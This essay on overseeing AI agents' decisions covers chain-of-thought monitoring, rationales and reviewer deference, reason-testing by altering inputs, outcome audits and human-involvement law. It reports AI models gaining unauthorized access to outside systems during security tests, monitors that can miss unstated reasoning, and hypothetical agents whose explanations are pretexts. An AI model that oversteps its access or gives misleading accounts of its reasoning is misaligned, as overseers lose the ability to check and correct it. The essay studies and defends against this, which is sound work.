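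Monitoring a model's chain of thought may not stay reliable. Researchers from several competing AI companies and other institutions call it a "fragile opportunity" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues that it can fail even when a model needs to write out its reasoning.

METR's evidence is most reassuring about complicated misconduct. An agent that wanted to hide a payment across several accounts would probably have to plan it in writing. But an agent can pay a duplicate invoice without any plan, because it never considers whether the company has already paid, and a monitor looking for suspicious reasoning would find none. The monitor would instead have to flag any payment request whose reasoning never mentions earlier payments.

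### What a rationale does to its reader

Even a reason that played no part in the decision could be useful if it helped people notice mistakes. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 entries in a competition for global health projects. They worked without AI, with a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail each entry, or with the recommendation plus a written rationale.

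Across 3,002 decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, and rationales increased this deference further. In the team's earlier working paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), rationales made people 12 percentage points more likely to follow the AI on subjective criteria but made no significant difference on factual ones. People may have relied on the rationale most where they had no facts to check it against.

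Versions of the experiment differ on whether this deference made decisions worse. In the 2025 conference paper, both groups with AI made better decisions than people working alone, and adding rationales did not improve decisions further. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that in a 2026 revision, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not, and people given rationales wrongly rejected promising entries substantially more often. In both versions, rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions.

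"Better" here means closer to the judgment of four experts, according to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post. Rejecting an unconventional project that the experts undervalued would therefore count as correct. The post also reports that people agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with or without a rationale, compared with 54% when they worked alone. If so, most of the deference came from the recommendation rather than the rationale.

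Other experiments give little reason to expect rationales to improve accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations made no meaningful difference compared with the AI's prediction alone. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found that explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Giving people arguments for and against an answer did help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

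When a reviewer becomes more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations, her approval can become weaker evidence that a recommendation is right. Suppose one recommendation in ten is wrong, and she refuses half of the wrong ones and a fifth of the right ones. About 6.5% of what she accepts is wrong. If persuasive rationales lead her to refuse only 30% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones, about 7.6% of what she accepts is wrong. She also accepts many more right recommendations, so the change could still be worthwhile where mistakes do little harm.

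Rationales may have other benefits. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment in which rationales did not make physicians' diagnoses significantly more accurate, but did bring the physicians' confidence closer to how often they were right. This can help reviewers recognize when they are unsure and should ask for help.

Having people write the reasons may not avoid the problem. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 experienced data analysts to evaluate a policy with help from an AI agent. For each of several choices between two defensible options, the researchers secretly tossed a coin to decide which option the agent would favor. The analysts went along with the agent on 86% of the analytical choices, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

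Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not a mistake. But anyone who read the analysts' justifications would have credited expert judgment with decisions that a coin toss had largely determined. Unlike Ross, the analysts probably weren't hiding anything, because more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

### Rules and contract awards written with AI

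In 2025, the *Washington Post* obtained a plan from the US DOGE Service, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to use AI to help repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026. Ascher and Lewis, in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, report that the plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-written proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. An average adult can read about 2,900 words in 12 minutes. At the rate planned for comments, an agency would get through the 700,000 comments on the fine-particle standard in under two hours. When Ascher and Lewis wrote, the plan's fate was unknown and the expected wave of repeals had not arrived.

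They argue that a rule approved this way might not count as reasoned, even if its text was convincing. An agency that relies on a mathematical model already has to explain and defend the model's assumptions. By the same logic, an agency that relies on a language model would have to explain how it chose and prompted the model and why it trusts the results. The law also requires agencies to consider the comments they receive. A federal appeals court has warned that depending on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach that duty, and an AI summary could be skewed too. Officials who merely sign what a model produced also risk having a court find that their reasons were contrived, as in the census case.

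Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and accept that agencies may keep people more involved than the proposal suggested. Their argument about deliberation would also be hard to use in court, because the *Morgan* cases limit the questioning of officials. A written plan to spend 12 minutes on each rule would help their argument, because it is evidence independent of the stated explanation.

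Contract awards raise the issue more directly, because federal rules require the official who chooses the winning bid to exercise "independent judgment" and document the rationale. In *Abdicated Judgment*, Tillipman imagines an official on a tight deadline who receives a 50-page evaluation from an AI tool, sees no obvious errors and adopts it. The resulting record is longer than before, but nobody in the agency can defend how the tool weighed quality against price.

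Tillipman acknowledges that officials have always relied on evaluations by their staff without reconstructing every step. AI tools differ, in her view, because an official can question a human evaluator, while a vendor may keep its tool's workings secret. An official can ask a chatbot to defend its answer, but that may produce only more persuasion. MIT Sloan quotes the researcher Hila Lifshitz as saying that systems like GPT-4 escalate persuasion when challenged.

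Tillipman wants an AI tool to give a rationale that is readable, follows the agency's criteria, points to specific content in the bids, and leaves evaluators free to reject it. These conditions would make the rationale much easier to check. But a model could meet the first three with reasons that had no effect on its ratings.

Cary Coglianese, a law professor, puts more weight on evidence that the tool works. In The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI’s Overconfidence*, he describes asking ChatGPT where the EPA should set its ozone limit. It confidently recommended lowering the limit from 70 to 60 parts per billion. He argues that the agency could not lawfully adopt that limit solely because ChatGPT recommended it, since officials would still have to examine the evidence and compare alternatives. But he sees nothing inherently unlawful in relying on a tool that an agency has validated.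 If a tool demonstrably outperforms people, refusing to use it could be arbitrary.

Coglianese's approach suits repeated decisions, such as whether to pay an invoice, because an agency can compare many of them with the right answer. If a tool has a strong enough record, its stated reasons matter less. Nobody can measure a success rate for a one-off choice like the ozone limit, so officials have to rely on the reasons. Even for repeated decisions, an agency can fail to validate its tool. DOGE staff used a language model to find veterans' health contracts that did not directly support patient care, and it apparently flagged some that supplied critical safety equipment. The employee who wrote the code later said he would never recommend running it and acting on its results.

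Arvind Salem, in The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, compares an AI system's unreliable explanations to pretext. Courts can't read officials' minds either, so they check procedure instead. Salem doubts that they should extend this compromise to AI, because agencies have to employ people but don't have to use AI. He also notes that officials swear an oath and that whistleblower laws protect those who speak candidly. These are real differences, but AI has the advantage that its decisions can be rerun without the stated reason.

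### Testing the reasons for a payment

Suppose the purchasing agent sends the April invoice to the manager with a short explanation. The invoice matches a genuine purchase order, and a signed delivery note shows that the desks arrived, so the company should pay the $18,400.

A reviewer can first compare each claim with the company's records. The order exists, the amount matches and the warehouse did sign for the desks. These claims are all true, but the payment is wrong because the company already paid in March. If the agent had also claimed that there was no earlier payment for the order, the ledger would have shown at once that this was false. The company should therefore require every payment request to include a statement about earlier payments, with a reference to the ledger, because a reviewer can catch a false statement more easily than an omission.

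To find out whether the stated reasons affected the decision, the reviewer reruns the case with one fact changed at a time, as in the earlier test for past payments. The company's rules require both a matching order and proof of delivery, so a problem with either should stop the payment. The table gives invented results for two agents that wrote the same explanation.

| What the reviewer changes | Agent A asks to pay (out of 20 runs) | Agent B asks to pay (out of 20 runs) |
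|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| The delivery note lists only half the desks | 1 | 19 |
| The purchase order is for a smaller amount | 0 | 20 |
| Both of these | 0 | 19 |
| The supplier is one the company has never used | 20 | 2 |

Agent A's stated reasons are its real ones. Agent B pays familiar suppliers and hardly responds to the order or the delivery note, so its explanation is in effect a pretext. Both agents would still pay the duplicate, because the order and the delivery note are genuine. But the company can fix Agent A by adding a check for earlier payments, while Agent B's explanations don't show what needs fixing.

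A third agent might keep asking to pay if the reviewer changes either document alone but stop if both change, because it treats each as sufficient. Changing one at a time would make both reasons look irrelevant, so the reviewer has to test combinations too. The altered documents also need to be plausible and consistent with the rest of the file. If the reviewer deletes the delivery note, the agent may react to the file being obviously incomplete.

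Refusals need a different test because a payment can fail several conditions at once, and any one of them is enough to refuse it. Suppose the agent refuses the April invoice because it lacks a cost code. The supplier adds the code and resubmits it, and the agent then refuses it as a duplicate. The first explanation was true, but the supplier couldn't learn from it everything required to get paid.

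Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, measured how often language models give a correct reason for a refusal but omit others that also apply. The refusals came from exact rule systems, such as those for public housing and food assistance. In one case, a family was ineligible for public housing both because it had too many assets and because it owned a suitable home, but the model mentioned only the assets. Where a refusal had several causes, 17,859 explanations gave at least one complete and correct reason. In 37% of these, the applicant would still have been refused after changing everything the explanation cited.

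When Arunkumar V asked AI judges whether the reasons were correct, the judges accepted nearly every explanation. A strong judge was much better at spotting bad explanations when asked whether acting on them would work. The leading companies' models gave workable explanations for 92% to 99% of refusals with several causes, but most of the models that reasoned before answering fell below 80% when there were four or more independent causes. Asking for every rule behind the refusal helped all the open models that had room to improve. A company could ask its purchasing agent to list every rule behind its refusal of an invoice, correct every item in a test copy, and see whether the agent then approves it.

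## Audits that check decisions against the right answer

An agent can give its real reasons and still be wrong, as when the purchasing agent pays the duplicate invoice. An outcome audit ignores those reasons and compares a sample of finished decisions with an independent judgment of what was right. It comes closer to measuring correctness than any other check on an agent's actions, but its results depend heavily on who decides what counts as an error.

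### How an outcome audit works

Suppose the company's agents decided 100,000 invoices last year, and the company wants to know how many they got wrong.

The audit starts with a complete list of the decisions, including refusals, and draws 300 at random. A complete list is hard to get. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which the company noticed only while assembling files to share with METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. No random sample of the original list could have revealed the fourth incident,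 because the list left out those transcripts.

Next, the company removes the agent's decision and explanation from each file, because people who see a recommendation tend to follow it. It also removes any record of later events, such as a supplier returning the money.

Experts then decide each case from scratch, using everything the company knew at the time, including the ledger that the manager never saw. Two experts should work separately, with a third to settle disagreements. If the two often disagree, the question may have several defensible answers, and the experts should mark a decision wrong only if it matches none of them.

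Finally, the company compares the experts' answers with the agents' and estimates the error rate. If 15 of the 300 decisions were wrong, the best estimate is 5%, and the true rate is probably between about 3% and 8%.

If an audit finds no serious errors in a sample of 300 decisions, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 1% by the usual 95% standard, or 1,000 in 100,000 decisions. This is because the chance of finding none in 300 cases is (1−q)³⁰⁰, where q is the true rate, and that chance is 4.9% when q is 1%. In general, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample of n cases is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. The total number of decisions hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

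If large payments matter most, the company can sample them more heavily. Suppose 2% of invoices are large, and the company audits 150 large ones and 150 small ones. The experts find six errors among the large invoices (4%) and three among the small ones (2%). Because small invoices make up 98% of the total, the overall error rate is about 2%. Pooling the two samples would overstate it at 3%, or nine errors in 300.

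The experts make mistakes too, which matters most when wrong decisions are rare. Suppose 1% of decisions are wrong, and the experts recognize 90% of the wrong ones but also mistakenly reject 3% of the right ones. They will report an error rate of about 3.9%, and most of the decisions they reject will be right. The company can correct for this if it tests the experts on cases with known answers to learn how often they are wrong.

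An audit of this kind estimates how common errors are but seldom finds any particular one. If 100 of the 100,000 payments were duplicates, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 26% chance of including any of them. A search of the ledger for repeated amounts to the same supplier would find far more, but the company has to know to look for duplicates. The experts in an audit, however, may notice kinds of error that nobody had thought to search for.

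### Quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals hears veterans' appeals of government decisions on disability and other benefits. A veteran who loses there can appeal to a specialized federal court. In 1998 the Board set up a quality review program that looked much like an outcome audit. It randomly selected 5% to 10% of judges' draft decisions, and a team of full-time attorneys checked them for legal errors. When the attorneys found one, they wrote the judge a memo so the judge could correct the draft before the Board issued it. The program was supposed to measure accuracy and reduce reversals on appeal.

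The Board chose the drafts at random, so researchers could compare reviewed and unreviewed decisions as in an experiment. *Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison using data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2002 to 2016. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the court reversed the Board. The estimates were precise, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large benefit. David Ames, one of its four authors, had run the Board's review office.

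The comparison leaves out deterrence: the prospect of review might have made judges more careful with every draft, including those the program didn't select. But the program also failed to correct errors in the drafts it reviewed, for reasons the researchers identified.

The Board published the share of reviewed drafts without errors as its accuracy rate. The rate stayed between 91% and 95% for more than a decade, and the Board cited it to Congress. Every error the attorneys recorded made the Board look worse, so it had a reason to define errors narrowly. A defect that didn't count as an error produced no memo to prompt the judge to fix it. Two of the researchers report in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the attorneys found defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate that the court found it in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that the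 attorneys had called error-free, the court sent back about three-quarters of them.

The accuracy rate also hardly changed when conditions that should have affected it did. The Board decided 62% more cases in 2018 than in 2017 (85,288, up from 52,661) and still reported 94% accuracy for 2018. One judge told the researchers that this pressure meant signing decisions the judge would once have refused to sign: "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, concludes that the Board used the program to satisfy Congress with the appearance of accuracy.

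Veterans choose which decisions to appeal, so the three-quarters figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of all the Board's decisions were wrong. But even a modest number of appeals would undermine the reported 94%. If veterans had appealed one in twelve of the decisions that the attorneys called error-free, the court would have sent back about 6% of them. That would roughly double the Board's reported error rate, before counting any mistakes that nobody appealed.

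The court's rulings aren't an ideal standard either. The court often sends a decision back because the Board explained it badly, but a badly explained refusal may still be right. Neither the attorneys nor the court decided afresh whether each veteran in a random sample qualified for benefits, so the study can't be used to estimate how many veterans got the wrong answer.

In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticized how the Board chose its samples and calculated its accuracy rate. GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2005) reported that the department had taken steps to fix both. But better sampling could not fix the narrow definition of an error, which was still in place when GAO testified before a House subcommittee in November 2023.

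That testimony, GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), reports that in fiscal year 2022 the Board's attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts from its newer appeals system, an accuracy rate of 91.9%. The Board says its yearly figures are accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points. However, the attorneys could count only "undebatable" errors, and most of the team and its chief had to agree on each one. Judges could then ignore the memo, and the Board didn't track whether they corrected anything.

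The Board also had no written procedure for calculating the rate. One official worked it out, and nobody checked the result. The Board had lost the original data for two of the four years that GAO examined, so GAO couldn't verify those figures. The court was sending back more than 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed, at least in part. About three-quarters of the reasons it gave concerned inadequate explanations. Board officials replied that the court has wide freedom to send cases back because the law doesn't define an adequate explanation. They may be right, but they hadn't studied what caused these rulings. The Board generally accepted three of GAO's four recommendations and rejected the fourth, which was to study whether its judges decided similar cases consistently.

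An organization that audits its AI agents could easily repeat this mistake. If the team that runs the agents also defines what counts as an error, reviews the sample and reports the score to management, it will be under the same pressure as the Board. The organization should have someone outside the team define errors before anyone sees the results. It should also track corrections separately from the score, so that finding an error counts in the auditors' favor.

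### Peer review among food-safety inspectors

Daniel Ho, who led the veterans' study, got a better result with restaurant inspectors in King County, Washington. In the trial reported in *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017), he and the county's health department randomly assigned half of the food-safety inspectors to peer review. According to Stanford Law School, these inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. The two visited the same establishment, scored its violations separately, and then discussed where they differed.

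The paired inspectors disagreed 60% of the time about the same kitchens. The department used these disagreements to identify confusing parts of the health code and write guidance on them. The trial then compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both groups carried out alone. Inspectors in the peer review group recorded 17% to 19% more violations than those in the other group, and their scores appeared to vary less from one inspector to the next.

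Finding more violations doesn't necessarily mean the inspections were more accurate, since the trial had no independent record of what was in each kitchen. Greater consistency is better evidence of improvement, because when two inspectors disagree about the same refrigerator, at least one of them is usually wrong. But inspectors could still have become more consistent by making the same mistake.

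The two programs differed in ways that may explain their results. The inspectors formed their own views before hearing their colleague's, while the Board's attorneys started from a judge's finished draft. The inspectors' disagreements were used for training, while the attorneys' findings lowered a published score. Inspecting a kitchen is also simpler than deciding a veteran's claim, which can involve thousands of pages, so peer review might not have worked at the Board. Peer review would be easy to try with people who approve AI agents' actions. Each week, two managers could separately judge the same 20 requests and then discuss the ones they disagree on.

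### When results are slow or depend on luck

Outcome audits work best for questions like whether the company owes a sum of money, where experts can establish the right answer from the records. For decisions such as hiring someone or approving a research project, experts may have no better way to judge than to wait for the results. People put too much weight on such results. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate decisions made under uncertainty. In one case, a physician chose an operation that would relieve a patient's heart condition but carried an 8% risk of death. Students rated the decision as better when the patient lived than when he died, although they knew everything the physician had known. When the researchers asked some of the students whether the result should affect their ratings, they said it shouldn't, but it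 had affected them anyway.

Comparing agents by their results also takes more data than people expect. If one agent's decisions turn out well 60% of the time and another's 50% of the time, a company would need nearly 400 results from each to have a good chance of telling them apart. If each result takes a year to arrive, both agents will probably be obsolete before the comparison is finished. Reviewers could learn something useful in a week by looking at how the agents decided, such as whether they checked references or considered alternatives.

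In two experiments reported in 1996, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates found that people made better judgments when they expected to have to justify their procedure. Expecting to answer only for results didn't help. One plausible explanation is that people who have to justify their method pay more attention to the evidence, while people judged only on results just feel more pressure.

A longer study by Welton Chang, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2017) found the reverse. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to answer for their process, their accuracy, both or neither. Forecasters who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for process, and the gap grew over time. Those who answered for process were better at sharing what they knew, which helped other people forecast. People in the tournament had more chance to find out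 which methods worked than people in a short laboratory task, because they made many forecasts and learned how they turned out.

Judging process therefore makes most sense where results are few, late or mostly due to luck. Even then, someone has to show that the process leads to good decisions. A company could test its list of required steps on cases where it knows the right answer. If agents that follow every step are wrong as often as agents that skip some, completing the list is no evidence that a decision was right.

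### Caputo's deference to audit

Caputo proposes that courts rely on audits when a government agency uses AI. Under his "deference to audit", a court would ask whether the agency had properly tested the system, rather than whether its explanation was convincing. If it had, and someone independent had verified this, the court would presume that the technical parts of the decision were reasonable. People could still challenge the decision by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests missed.

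The evidence would go into a "Model and System Dossier", which would become part of the official record of the agency's decision. It would cover:

- what the system decides, whether a person reviews its output, and how often that person actually overrides it
- where its data came from
- its error rates, including any differences between groups of people
- attempts to make it fail, and what the agency did about the weaknesses they revealed
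- how the agency will notice if performance declines
- what explanations the system can give, and their known limits
- every change to the system, and who is responsible for it
- anything a vendor refuses to disclose

A system that sorts mail would need much less documentation than one that recommends refusing disability benefits.

Developers update AI systems often, and an update can change who gets a benefit even if the written rule stays the same. Caputo would therefore require the agency to update the dossier after a "material" change, announce the change and explain its expected effects. A change might be material if it noticeably altered the share of applications approved, the factors that drive decisions or the treatment of particular groups, or if the agency switched to a different kind of model. Caputo argues that if an update in effect amends a rule, the law on amending rules should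 apply.

He raises the obvious objection that his plan adds more procedure, even though he thinks procedure has already slowed government too much. He replies that the plan fits existing institutions, that the cost of auditing may grow more slowly than the amount of work audited, and that AI may eventually allow direct checks on whether a system pursues the right goals. The first reply explains why courts might adopt the plan but doesn't show that it would be less of a burden. The third depends on research that he acknowledges may not succeed.

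The second reply is the most important, and we can test it with arithmetic. If experts charge $100 to judge a case, an audit of 300 cases costs $30,000. That is 30 cents per decision if the agency makes 100,000 decisions, and 3 cents if it makes a million. A court that examines an agency's reasoning one rule at a time gets no such savings. However, to get reliable error rates for ten groups of claimants, the agency needs a separate sample for each group, and new samples after each material change. With four changes a year, the annual cost rises to $1.2 million. Small changes in the error rate take even larger samples to detect. To have a good chance of noticing that an update had raised the rate from 2% to 3%, the agency would need about 3,800 cases from each version.

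The agency can reduce this cost by running the old and new versions on the same past cases. It needs experts only for the cases where the two versions disagree, because the change can't have affected the error rate in the others. Whether Caputo's plan reduces the burden therefore depends on technical choices like this one, and on how low the law sets the threshold for a material change. He accepts that the claim could be false, and writes that the dossier will be just another layer of procedure if the cost of audits rises in step with the complexity of the systems.

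The Board of Veterans' Appeals suggests a more serious danger. It had a random sample, expert reviewers and a published accuracy rate, and a court that checked only for those things might have deferred to it. Caputo recognizes that an agency's own auditors may lack independence or share its blind spots, so he would add outside auditors such as GAO and a central office for high-impact systems. But outside auditors who only confirmed that the agency followed its audit plan would still have accepted the Board's definition of an error, so they need to judge some of the cases themselves. Courts have much better reason to defer to an audit when it includes an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong.

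### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Random sampling can't measure how likely an AI model is to cause a catastrophe, so a developer that says the risk is low has to argue for it. An outsider can then examine both the conclusion and the argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes such an argument about misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice throughout their behavior, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment Anthropic considers more likely.

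In METR's October 2026 assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than that Anthropic's training or safeguards had worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. To the extent that Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion even if the risk were higher, its conclusion is weak evidence that the risk was low.

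METR's reasons for agreeing with Anthropic matter for future models because confidence based on a model's limited capabilities disappears as capabilities improve. Anthropic would then need the evidence about training and safeguards that METR found lacking.

The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR could test whether the evidence supported the conclusion but couldn't look for evidence that Anthropic had left out. The internal version did include examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that it did neither, and that its feedback led to minor changes but didn't alter their conclusions.

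METR has separated these two judgments in other reviews. In May 2026 it found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research. In November it reviewed the August report's section on the same subject, this time with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

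Greater access made it harder for outsiders to check METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't judge the missing evidence themselves. METR says much of that evidence has several plausible readings. A second auditor with the same access could examine it and check whether METR's conclusions depend on how METR interpreted it.

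## Legal duties to keep a human in the decision, and what they are for

An organization can audit its AI agents thoroughly without anyone reviewing a particular decision before it takes effect. Several laws restrict unreviewed decisions that seriously affect people, such as refusing a loan or dismissing a worker, and call for a human to take part. Some mainly require someone to be present. Others also require that the person understand the system, have the power to overrule it, or influence the result. A doctor who signs every denial that an insurer's software recommends may be present, competent and free to refuse, and still have no influence on the result.

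### Automated decisions in EU data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits apply to health data.

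In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million under this article and a related duty to inform people. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes the fine as the second-largest under European privacy law. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers it suspected of fraud and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that nobody assessed a case before the driver lost income. The violation was the lack of human involvement, so the regulator did not need to show that Uber had blocked the wrong drivers. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final decision, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

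Article 22 is harder to apply when a human takes part but mostly follows the software. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for lenders. SCHUFA told OQ her score but would not reveal how it had weighed the factors behind it, and it argued that lenders made the actual decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications. If only the lender's final step counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to.

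This test measures how much the score influences the result, not how carefully the human checks it. Suppose a loan officer reads every file with a low score, approves the 2% in which she finds the score misleading, and refuses the rest. Low scores still lead to refusal in almost all cases, even though she has considered each application. The Court took the German findings as given, so it did not have to say how much independent checking would have been enough.

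The rule may change, because the European Commission has proposed letting companies rely on the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed their position on the wider package in October 2026, before negotiations on the final text.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

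Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many used for credit scoring and hiring, so that people can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar (wording as reproduced by activeMind.legal). A separate article requires organizations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An overseer who has never overruled the system could meet all of these requirements.

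The Act also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and examines how hard the duty would be to enforce. It is much harder for a regulator to tell whether a warning changed anyone's behavior than to check that the manual contains one. An overseer who knows about automation bias may still approve cases without proper review if 500 are due by evening.

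These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 that year delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

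### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK changed its version of Article 22 in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", according to the data protection regulator's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (ICO, 2026). The regulator describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. Companies can automate significant decisions more freely, as long as they tell people and let them comment, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

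Under the draft guidance, as Stevens & Bolton summarize it, a reviewer needs real authority, an understanding of the output and the ability to override it. Since at least 2019, the regulator has also looked for reviewers' influence on the decision. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes the regulator's warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. This is a better test than the agreement rate alone, because the careful loan officer could pass it by producing her notes.

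The American privacy group EPIC objects that the rules leave a "massive loophole" when a person acts solely on the system's conclusion. The regulator could answer that such a person is not meaningfully involved, but someone would have to prove it. The regulator's review of how more than 30 employers used automated tools in recruitment gives EPIC reason to worry. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the employers often relied solely on the tools, without effective human oversight. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* still described the final guidance as forthcoming.

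### California and the US federal government

California's privacy agency has written the most concrete definition of human involvement. Its regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that already use automated tools for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. A tool falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyzes it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business has to notify people, explain the tool on request, and usually let them opt out, although it can often offer an appeal to a human instead of an opt-out. An investigator could check whether a reviewer opened the relevant file, which is easier than judging whether the reviewer's involvement was "meaningful".

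The main guidance for federal agencies is a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025, replacing one from 2024. It classifies AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, monitor them, train the people who operate them and ensure suitable human oversight. They should also offer timely human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate. The memorandum gives agencies much more discretion than California gives businesses, and does not specify how closely anyone must examine an individual decision. However, the testing it requires can provide evidence of accuracy that a reviewer's signature cannot.

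### Doctors who sign denials in batches

In 2023, ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported on how the American health insurer Cigna rejected certain claims. Software compared the code for each treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged any combination that Cigna did not cover. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches, without opening patients' files. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

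That adds up to about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes per case, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly 78 doctors working full-time for the two months. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process speeds up payment for common, inexpensive services. It also said the process does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment, but a patient whose claim is denied can still end up with the bill.

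The table estimates how each rule would treat a similar process if it applied.

| Rule | What it requires of the human | Would a batch signature be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Presence in the text; the SCHUFA ruling adds a test of the software's influence | Probably not, because the software determines the result |
| EU AI Act | Competence and power to overrule | Possibly, if the doctor could open the file and refuse |
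| UK data protection law | Competence, power and influence, according to draft guidance | Probably not, because the doctor could not demonstrate a real assessment |
| California privacy rules | Competence, power, and analysis of the relevant information | No, if the doctor looked at nothing else |
| US federal guidance | Training and suitable oversight, with appeals | Possibly, because it sets no standard for examining each case |

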